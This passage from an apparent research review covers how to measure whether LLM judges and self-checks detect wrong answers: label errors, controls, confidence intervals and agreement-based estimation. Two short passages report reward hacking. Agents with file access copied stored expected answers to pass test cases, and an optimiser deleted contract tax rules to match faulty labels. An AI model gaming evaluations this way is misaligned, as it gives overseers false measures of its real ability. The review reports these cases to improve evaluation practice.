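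Labelling a larger share of the answers a judge rejected finds more errors, but it biases the estimate of the judge's accuracy unless the sample is weighted. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 20% of the wrong ones (a specificity of 0.2), so that J is 0.10. The judge rejects 120 answers. A team that labels all 120, plus a random 120 of the 880 accepted answers, will measure a sensitivity of 0.55, a specificity of 0.65 and a J of 0.20, twice the true value. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) warns of it in audits that use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Sampling at random within the accepted and rejected groups, then weighting by group size, corrects the bias. In this example, each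 accepted answer in the sample counts as 880/120, or about 7.3, answers.

Harder questions also produce more errors, but a J measured on them may not hold for easier ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that labels online posts. If the most-viewed posts are also the hardest to label, error rates from a sample chosen for convenience will be wrong for the posts that matter most.

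### Sources of ground truth and their errors

| Source | How it decides | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the output with a stored answer | The stored answer is wrong, or the comparison fails on a correct answer in other words |
| Hidden tests | Run the code | They miss a bug, or require a detail that the task never mentioned |
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a formal proof | The formal statement differs from the theorem that someone meant to prove |
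| Expert panel | Specialists read and score the output | Experts disagree or overlook faults, and their time is expensive |
| Stronger model | Grades the output | It may make the same mistakes as the judge under test |

Proof checkers make the fewest mistakes of any source of ground truth, but they only check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, and few tasks come with such a statement. For essays, advice and research, an expert panel is often the only source of ground truth that doesn't involve another model.

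Errors can also enter the labels after the experts have finished. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running optimisers, systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Human reviewers had labelled contract clauses, but the program that loaded their labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the model under test lost points for pointing this out. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions, which raised agreement with the labels but made the model worse at its job.

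Hiding the ground truth from the model being tested also takes care. In Wahi's early runs, agents with access to files found the stored results of previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, but only 68.1% once they had no files to search. A faulty case exposed the copying because its expected answer reported an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Nothing in the contract supports that answer, so an agent that passed must have seen the answer key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. The same precaution makes sense for a judge that can open files or search the web.

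### How wrong labels shrink J

Formulas for sensitivity and specificity normally assume that the reference is always right, an assumption that *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* states explicitly. We can see the effect of reference errors in a balanced set where a share e of the labels is wrong, equally often for correct and incorrect outputs and regardless of the judge's verdict.

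Of the outputs labelled correct, a share 1 − e really are correct and a share e are not. The judge therefore accepts

(1 − e) × sensitivity + e × (1 − specificity)

of that group. Of the outputs labelled incorrect, it accepts

(1 − e) × (1 − specificity) + e × sensitivity

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured J = (1 − 2e) × true J

A J of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40 if 10% of the labels are wrong, to 0.25 if 25% are wrong, and to 0 if 50% are wrong.

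Wrong labels distort the measurement more when few of the answers are incorrect. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 answers are correct and 5% of the labels are wrong. The labels mark 190 answers as incorrect, but 95 of those are correct answers that the judge rightly accepts, so the measured J is about half the true one. In general, label errors multiply J by a factor equal to the share of truly correct outputs in the group labelled correct minus their share in the group labelled incorrect. The same factor applies to AUROC's distance from 0.5, according to a formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019). On a balanced set with 10% wrong labels, an AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74.

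Random labelling errors multiply J by a factor less than 1, so they can lower a positive J but can't make a J of zero positive. A low J may therefore be due to errors in the answer key. A second person can recheck a random sample of the labels in each group to estimate the factor, and dividing the measured J by it corrects for the errors.

### Why agreement with another model is not ground truth

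That reasoning fails when the labels are wrong on the same outputs as the judge, which can easily happen when a second model supplies the labels. For example, a judge that accepts 50 of 100 correct answers and 50 of 100 incorrect ones has a J of 0. If a second model mislabels 20 answers in each group, all of them answers the judge also got wrong, it labels 20 rejected correct answers as incorrect and 20 accepted incorrect answers as correct. The judge then accepts 70 of the 100 answers labelled correct and 30 of the 100 labelled incorrect, so J appears to be 0.40. If the second model's errors had all been on answers the judge got right, J would have appeared to be −0.40.

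If the labels are 80% accurate, a judge that carries no information can therefore score anywhere from −0.40 to 0.40. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) makes a similar calculation for diagnostic models, with a best case in which the model and the labeller agree as much as possible and a worst case in which they agree as little as possible.

Shared preferences between models are enough to cause this, even without shared knowledge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that if answer length affects both the confidence score and the method that marks answers as correct, AUROC is biased in a consistent direction, which a larger sample doesn't fix. The paper also offers the hypothesis that vocabulary and writing style could have the same effect when one model states its confidence and another grades the answers.

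A stronger model can still be a useful labeller if people have checked a large enough random sample of its labels to show how often it is wrong and whether its errors coincide with the judge's. High agreement between the two models can't replace that check.

### Controls

A judge may have a J well above zero without doing what its users think it does. Each of these controls rules out one other explanation for a high J.

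| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Use the probability that the model gave its answer as a score | The verdict adds nothing to a signal that was already available |
| Use the length of the output as a score | The judge favours longer or shorter answers, which happen to be correct more often |
| Train a predictor that sees only the question's difficulty | The judge recognises hard questions and ignores the answer |
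| Swap the order of the options | The judge favours a position, such as the first |
| Reword the request in several ways | The result depends on one lucky or unlucky phrasing |
| Ask in a fresh context and in the same conversation | The earlier conversation, and not the answer itself, drives the verdict |
| Have a different model judge the same outputs | The model's success comes from special access to its own errors |

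Phalod's experiments show how much the choice of baseline matters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.886. Two baselines based on the answer's probability did worse: averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's length gave 0.555, and summing them gave 0.753. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the self-check scored 0.667, which beat the averaged version (0.593) but not the summed one (0.742). If Phalod had used only the averaged version, self-checking would have seemed worth the extra computation on both sets. The comparison with the summed version is slightly uneven, though, because that version sometimes selects a different answer and Phalod scored it on the answers it selected.

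Prompt wording mattered less for the same model, whose AUROC changed by less than 0.01 between two prompts. But a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.620 to 0.548 when the wording changed, so a test using only one prompt could have found either a weak signal or almost none.

Question difficulty is probably the most important control, because it affects almost every set of questions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models either answer each question or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers. A model that passes on questions it would have got wrong may be responding to its own limits, or simply to signs that the question is hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, human ratings of difficulty where available and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated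 people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between a model's choice and its earlier success on the question was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. These models judged their ability before answering, but the same controls work for judgements of finished answers. Comparing only answers to the same question, as the within-prompt correlation does, controls for difficulty more cleanly.

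Showing the judge every pair of outputs in both orders tests for position bias. A judge that always picks the first output is right in 70% of pairs if the better one happens to come first in 70% of them. When every pair is shown in both orders, its score falls to 50% and its choices contradict each other. Comparing judgements made in a fresh context with those made in the same conversation gives results that are harder to interpret. In the same conversation, the model can reread its working, which may contain clues that the final answer lacks, but it has also just committed to that answer. A higher J in the same conversation suggests that the clues are useful, while a lower one suggests that the commitment is distorting the verdict.

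When a different model has judged the same outputs, self-evaluation has compared poorly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This undermines the idea that a model has a large advantage in judging its own work, but Llama's judgement can still be informative. Qwen may simply be better at answering the questions.

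The choice of questions can make even a test against ground truth misleading. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's correctness from either that model's internal activity or another model's. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the other model's activity can predict success well on a random sample. This could hide any information about correctness that only the first model's activity contains. Questions on which the two models disagree give a fairer test. On mathematics questions of this kind, a model's own activity still had no advantage.

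Choi and colleagues provide a good template for the last step. They had eight models judge each other's answers and recorded sensitivity and the acceptance rate for incorrect answers separately for each of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On questions with images, 70% of GPT-5.5's verdicts were right. It accepted 84% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, was 0.44. No model judged its own answers, so a test of self-evaluation would need to add those eight pairs.

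### The standard error of J

For a fixed cut-off, J is the difference between two independent proportions, as Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, notes. Its standard error follows directly:

standard error of J = √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of correct outputs + specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of incorrect outputs]

Suppose a team labels 200 answers and finds that 160 are correct. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2, so J is 0.10. The standard error is

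√(0.9 × 0.1 / 160 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) = √(0.00056 + 0.00400) ≈ 0.068

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.13. The interval therefore runs from −0.03 to 0.23, which is consistent with either a useless judge or one that might be worth having.

The 40 incorrect answers account for 88% of the variance. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the same rates give a margin of about 0.10, so J is barely distinguishable from zero. Adding 40 incorrect answers to the original 200 reduces the margin from 0.132 to 0.099, while adding 160 correct ones reduces it only to 0.128.

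Incorrect outputs are therefore the scarce resource, and they become scarcer as models improve. Finding 100 errors takes about 500 labels if the model is right 80% of the time and about 2,000 if it is right 95% of the time. Taking several answers to each question produces more errors, but answers to the same question tend to fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to different questions. (Eye researchers have this problem with the two eyes of one patient.)

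The bootstrap is an easy way to get an interval for AUROC and other measures. Phalod drew examples at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set was as large as the original, recomputed the difference between two AUROCs, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test set contains several answers per question, the draw should pick whole questions, with all their answers.

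The simple formula for an interval around J works badly when a group is small or a rate is close to 0 or 1. Shan recommends an interval based on the Wilson score method, which runs from −0.01 to 0.25 for the first example. In Shan's simulations with 20 cases in each group and a true J of 0.9, the Wilson-based interval contained the true value more than 99% of the time, while an older bootstrap interval almost never did. The simulations only cover J values of 0.4 and above, so they are less informative about judges that are close to useless.

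Both intervals for the worked example assume a cut-off chosen in advance. Collot and colleagues advise choosing it on separate labelled data. Choosing it on the test data inflates J, because the best of many cut-offs partly fits noise. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers and no tied scores, a judge whose scores carry no information would get an average J of about 0.08 this way.

### Showing that J is close to zero

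A paper may report "no significant relation" between self-evaluation and correctness only because its sample contained too few errors. Silveira and colleagues treat a J that is above zero, but not significantly so, as unresolved. Claiming that a judge is close to uninformative requires an equivalence test, which assumes the judge is informative unless the data show otherwise.

The first step is to decide, before looking at the data, what size of J is too small to matter. A J of 0.10 is a reasonable choice for filtering. If 80% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of all answers, a J of 0.10 means that 81.8% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of less than two percentage points. One then tests whether J is significantly below 0.10 and also significantly above −0.10. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between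 −0.10 and 0.10.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 78% of the incorrect ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.02. With 100 answers in each group, the 90% interval is −0.07 to 0.11. The result is not significantly different from zero, but the interval is too wide to show that J is close to zero. With 400 in each group, the interval is −0.03 to 0.07, which is narrow enough to show that J is close to zero.

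This test requires many labelled outputs. If J is 0 and the judge accepts 80% of all outputs, an 80% chance of passing requires about 275 correct and 275 incorrect outputs. For a model that is right 95% of the time, someone would have to label about 5,500 outputs to find that many errors. Halving the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of outputs needed.

Even a successful test of this kind covers only one cut-off. A judge that replies "correct" to everything has a J of 0, but its confidence might still be higher on the right answers. A claim that the judgement carries almost no information should therefore include an interval for AUROC that stays close to 0.5.

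### Six rounds of adjusting a judge

Many of these problems arose in a practical case from Wahi's report, in which a language model judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. The aim was to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. After each round, the system used the mismatches to revise the judge's instructions, then ran the judge again. The judge rated existing code, not its own output, but the method would be the same for self-evaluation.

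Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, settling disagreements by consensus. A strong model supplied the reference scores for the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. Wahi acknowledges that this is an example of the arrangement the paper argues against.

The two measures were exact match (the share of directories where the judge gave the same score as the reference) and mean absolute error (the average distance between the two scores).

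| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores, to curb leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks before the verdict | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
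| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the judge should look for and achieved little. Round 6 kept the same scoring criteria and only made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi's explanation is that a model that gives its score first will then produce reasons to justify it.

This is plausible, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 directories out of 54. Round 6 gained five directories over round 5 and three over the baseline, and each figure comes from a single run. Even if no directory got worse between rounds 5 and 6, five changes all in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, on a two-sided test. The fall in mean absolute error uses more of the data and may be stronger evidence.

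Wahi also reports that the judge reached 80% exact match on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on all 54 with the same instructions. That implies it matched on 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. The gap may also come from the reference scores, which people assigned for the 15 directories and a model assigned for the rest.

Neither measure shows whether the judge can tell good code from bad. In an earlier prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Mean absolute error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken version. A comparison with a constant score would have caught this, as would a count of unreadable replies. (Choi and colleagues do report theirs: 19 out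 of 413,581.)

Tuning on one set and testing on another guards against the overfitting that Wahi suspects. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program search for an automatic quality measure that agreed with ten reference items, then checked the result on a separate set that the search did not use. When they removed the safeguards around the reference items, the search produced a measure that detected nothing.

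## What can be learned without ground-truth labels, or with few

For a model that is right 95% of the time, showing that J is close to zero takes about 5,500 labels. Estimating quality from the judge's own verdicts, or from how often several judges agree, would take much less labelling. Wang claims this is impossible for calibration, but statisticians have known since 1979 how to estimate judges' error rates without ground truth. The two results rest on different assumptions, and both are basically right.

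### Wang's proof and a repair

Wang's theorem is based on the earlier argument about two worlds, in which a method without ground truth must give the same estimate of the ECE in both worlds although the true value differs. The theorem also assumes a limit, L, on how fast the calibration gap (accuracy minus confidence) can change with confidence. With L = 1, the gap can change by at most 10 points between 80% and 90% confidence.

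When L is at least 1, Wang sets the gap at every confidence level to 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so the ECE is also 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Because the two ECEs differ by 1, any single estimate must be off by at least 0.5 in at least one of the worlds.

The second world is impossible, however, because answers given with 80% confidence and a gap of 1 would have an accuracy of 180%. A gap of 1 can only occur at a confidence of zero.

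The proof still works if we replace that world with one where every answer is wrong. The gap at each confidence level is then minus the confidence, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence, and the worst-case error is at least half of that. For the three models Wang tested on MMLU, whose average confidence was 0.96 to 0.99, the bound only falls from 0.5 to between 0.48 and 0.495, but for a model with an average confidence of 0.6 it falls to 0.3.

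One of Wang's corollaries claims more than its proof shows, and is harder to fix. It states that, for every possible value of the ECE, any method without labels will be off by at least half that value in some world with that ECE. But a method that always returns 0.1 is right in every world where the ECE is 0.1. The proof shows only that the method must be off by at least half the ECE either in a world with that ECE or in the perfectly calibrated world.

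The theorem also covers worlds that can't exist, such as one where 7 × 8 = 56 is wrong. Wang applies the bound to any judge, however capable, but a judge that can do the multiplication can produce its own labels. The theorem is most relevant when the judge has no independent way to reach the answer, which is often the case when a model checks its own work.

### Wang's evidence

Wang also looked for the effect in real data, using the probability a model gave to its chosen answer as its confidence. On MMLU, the Spearman (rank) correlations were 0.55 to 0.95 between confidence and accuracy, and 0.39 to 0.53 between confidence and the size of the calibration gap. The figure's caption describes a "near-zero correlation", but none of the three correlations with the gap was close to zero, although two were not statistically significant.

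A correlation of 0.39 isn't near zero, and, as with J, a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few data. Wang's appendix reports a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which implies only three confidence levels. The p-values of the other non-significant correlations there imply between three and nine levels. With nine levels, a measured correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.86.

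Wang replies that the tests had enough power, because they detected the relation between confidence and accuracy. But that relation was stronger, and a test that detects a correlation of 0.9 can easily miss one of 0.4.

The counts don't agree either. The abstract reports non-significant results in 80% of model-benchmark pairs, while the results section reports 89% of 14 pairs. No whole number of pairs out of 14 gives 89% (12 would be 86% and 13 would be 93%). The appendix gives ten correlations, eight of them non-significant, which would fit the abstract's 80%.

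One of the two significant correlations probably comes from a grading error. According to the appendix, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got all 701 questions wrong on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing would get about half right. If every answer is wrong, the size of the gap equals the confidence, so their correlation must be exactly 1, which is the value the appendix reports.

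The theorem is a matter of logic, so these problems don't affect it. The correlations couldn't have confirmed it even without these problems. A model that is 12 points overconfident at every level has no correlation between confidence and gap, yet anyone who knew this could correct all of its confidence values by subtracting 12 points.

### How precisely labels can measure ECE

Even with labels, ECE is hard to measure precisely. Wang gives this limit for n labelled questions:

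smallest detectable difference in ECE ≈ (L × error rate / n)^(1/3)

With L = 1, the limit for MMLU and for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is

MMLU: (0.15 / 14,042)^(1/3) ≈ 0.022

GPQA Diamond: (0.50 / 198)^(1/3) ≈ 0.136

The cube root comes from a trade-off in bin width. Wide bins hide changes in the gap within each bin, while narrow bins contain too few questions to give precise results. For MMLU the best compromise is about 45 bins, where each source of error is about 0.022. Halving the limit takes eight times as many questions. GPQA Diamond would need about 47,000 questions to match MMLU's limit.

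Wang calls this a "verification tax" because the limit shrinks more slowly than the error rate as models improve. If a model's error rate on MMLU falls from 15% to 5%, the limit falls only from 0.022 to 0.015.

The formula is a rough guide at best, because it leaves out constant factors and L is difficult to estimate. Wang reports an L of 2.45 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU in one table and 5.00, the highest value the procedure allows, in another.

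The limit also describes a worst case, in which the gap keeps switching between overconfidence and underconfidence. Noise then makes small gaps look larger, because ECE ignores their sign. Wang's models were mostly just overconfident. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.84, and the difference of 0.12 almost equals its measured ECE of 0.118. Wang's 95% interval for that ECE is 0.113 to 0.124, which is far narrower than the supposed limit of 0.025 for this model. For a model like this, labels for 400 randomly chosen answers would be enough to measure accuracy, and so overconfidence, to within about four points.

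Wang also applies the calibration limit to differences in accuracy, which are much easier to measure. On the 1,534 law questions in MMLU, the best model scored 72% and the other two scored 68%. Wang treats this gap of about 4 points as noise because it is below the calibration limit of 17.5 points, but it is above the limit of about 2.3 points that Wang's own formula gives for accuracy.

Wang argues that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to check can reduce the limit to about √(error rate / n), regardless of L. With 2,000 labels per model on MMLU, this approach estimated ECE with errors of 0.008 to 0.009. But the proof assumes that the gap can't stay close to zero over a wide range of confidence, which L doesn't guarantee because it only limits how quickly the gap changes. The saving may therefore be real for the three models tested without holding in general.

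### Error rates from agreement

Without labels, any estimate requires an assumption about how the judges behave. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) argues that without one, the judges' scores generally can't identify the true ranking of models, even with unlimited data.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses one such assumption, that observers make their errors independently, to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. For judges of AI outputs, the assumption means that once we know whether an output is correct, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

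Three judges are enough to show how this works. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, so that J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a little algebra gives

2 × agreement − 1 = J of one judge × J of the other

Suppose judges A, B and C agree as follows.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
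|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the values for the two pairs that include A, then dividing by the value for B and C, leaves the square of A's J:

(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

A therefore has a J of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

Two judges wouldn't be enough, because a product of 0.48 fits J values of 0.8 and 0.6 but also 0.96 and 0.5. The calculation also needs all three judges to be informative. If C's J were 0, C would agree with A and with B half the time, and the formula for A's J would become zero divided by zero.

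In general, a judge's sensitivity and specificity differ, so there are seven unknowns: the base rate and two rates for each of the three judges. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they give seven equations. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that if every pattern occurs at least once, the equations have exactly two solutions. One is the truth, and the other swaps the correct and incorrect outputs. In the example, A's J could be −0.8 as well as 0.8, because three judges that are usually wrong would agree just as often as three that are usually right.

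Users normally settle this by assuming that most judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language model judges, picks the solution that fits the majority vote. Using a few labels to choose would be safer.

Dawid and Skene solved the equations by repeatedly refining a guess. One can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculating each judge's error rates against it. Those rates give a better estimate of which outputs are correct, which gives better error rates, and so on until the estimates stop changing. According to tutorial slides from EACL, a computational linguistics conference, this approach correctly labelled 743 items (about 93%) in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, three percentage points better than a majority vote.

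### What shared errors do to the estimate

According to the same slides, the independence assumption fails when some items are harder than others, because judges then tend to make mistakes on the same items. Preferences that the judges share can be an even bigger problem.

Suppose three judges can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but all favour long answers. Half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long. Each judge accepts about 95% of long answers and rejects about 95% of short ones. Any two judges then agree on about 90% of the answers, so 2 × agreement − 1 is about 0.8 for every pair. The calculation gives a squared J of about 0.8, a J of about 0.89 and an accuracy of about 95%. These are good estimates of how well the judges detect length, but their true J for correctness is 0.

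Adding judges doesn't reliably expose the problem. Four judges give 15 equations for nine unknowns, and the spare equations can reveal errors that only some of the judges share. But if the fourth judge also goes by answer length, all the equations will still fit, because the judges are independent once we know the length. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a newer method, CARE, that models correlations between judges without labels, but it also requires an assumption about what the judges have in common.

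### Agreement between repeated answers

Self-consistency is an especially risky use of agreement. It samples many answers to one question from the same model and treats their agreement as confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether the most common answer was correct. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. They collected 50 answers to each question they were assigned, or 265,000 in total.

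Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures, with agreement of at least 80% counted as acceptance.

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Agreement of 80% or more | Wrong despite that agreement | Approximate J |
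|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% of cases | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% of cases | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% of cases | 28% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% of cases | 48% | 0.12 |

The largest model agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least informative. When at least 80% of its answers matched, the common answer was right 52% of the time, compared with about 35% otherwise. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, and its agreement was a better guide to whether the answer was right. The exact values of J are less certain, because two other groups of runs with GPT-4.1 mini, also without step-by-step reasoning, give 0.16 and 0.21. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used.

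Ding later repeated the comparison using known model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, and the two models were equally accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was less informative. These models date from April 2025 and were not trained to reason at length, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

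Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though the intervals around these figures overlap.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree so much. They treated the model's answers to each question as independent random draws from a fixed set of probabilities, which they estimated from other participants' runs. On GPQA Diamond, independent draws reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in cases where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME they reproduced 59% to 78%, and differences between runs, such as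 different prompts, could account for the rest.

This is why more samples from one model can't replace the independent judges that Dawid and Skene's method needs. The samples may be independent of each other once we know the model's probability of giving each answer, but knowing only the correct answer isn't enough to make them independent. Fifty samples identify the model's most common answer very reliably, and another fifty add almost no information about whether that answer is right. Agreement can still save computation. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

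### Agreement between different models

Even models from different companies often agree on wrong answers. Ding ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 14 of the same questions wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option. Ding estimates that they would have matched on about five if their wrong choices had been unrelated. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess agreement wasn't statistically significant. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for some of these questions, including one where all four models chose the same option and the key lists another.

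Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on a larger scale. They built ten judges from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and had them choose between two responses in 1,133 pairs with known preferences. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

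10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The ten judges' average error rate is therefore about as noisy as that of three or four independent judges, but a vote among four of the ten might still be less accurate than a vote among all ten.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding the weak judges to the vote didn't make it more accurate.

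Errors in the reference labels could explain much of the 0.56 error correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same mistake. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges that matched 92% of the labels would still show an error correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect, but they tested this with the ten weaker judges, which make far more mistakes than the labels plausibly contain. Each of the three strong judges disagreed with the labels on only about 30 of the 400 pairs, so a person could recheck all the disputed pairs in a day or two.

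## Self-checks on questions with a known answer

Questions with an answer key provide the cleanest test of self-evaluation, because checking the answers is easy and mostly reliable. Two early studies that used such questions seem to contradict each other. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concluded that large models can often judge correctly whether their own answers are right. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models choose the best of their own answers and found that the choices were mostly no better than random picks.

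### Recognising a right answer and choosing the best one

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming problems (HumanEval) and Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word in a story. They measured the model's P(True) after each answer.

The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. The model also judged better when it saw five of its own answers to the question before judging one of them, though this helped less with code and mathematics than with short answers.

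The probabilities were poor when the prompt contained no worked examples from the task. On arithmetic, almost every answer got a probability above 0.5, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Adding 20 examples mainly improved probability calibration and did little for AUROC. This would be expected if the model mostly learned from the examples how often such answers are right, which is enough to shift all its probabilities towards the base rate. The 20 examples came from the same test, so they also served as a small labelled set.

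Kadavath and colleagues also trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would get a question right, without showing it an answer. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on Lambada. These figures can't be applied to P(True), because the model had no answer to judge.

The P(True) results don't control for question difficulty, so they may partly reflect how easy the questions are. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their trained predictor, but it applies to P(True) too.

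Jiang and colleagues ran a test that question difficulty can't distort in this way. A model answered each question several times, with some randomness, then saw all its answers together and chose the one it judged best. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of a random one, which is the score the model would get by answering once. They tested 14 models on GSM8K and TriviaQA, which have answer keys, and on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions), where other models graded the answers.

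The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | GSM8K: random pick | GSM8K: model's choice | TriviaQA: random pick | TriviaQA: model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% | 76.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6% | 94.3% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

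Only two improvements in the study were statistically significant, those of LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA. Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve the LLaMA-2 chat models' prompts by doubling and tripling the number of examples and adding written reasoning to the examples, but the models' choices still did about as well as random picks, or worse.

The paper takes this as evidence that models are not reliably better at judging than at answering. That seems right for weak models, but there are two reasons the evidence is less clear for stronger ones.

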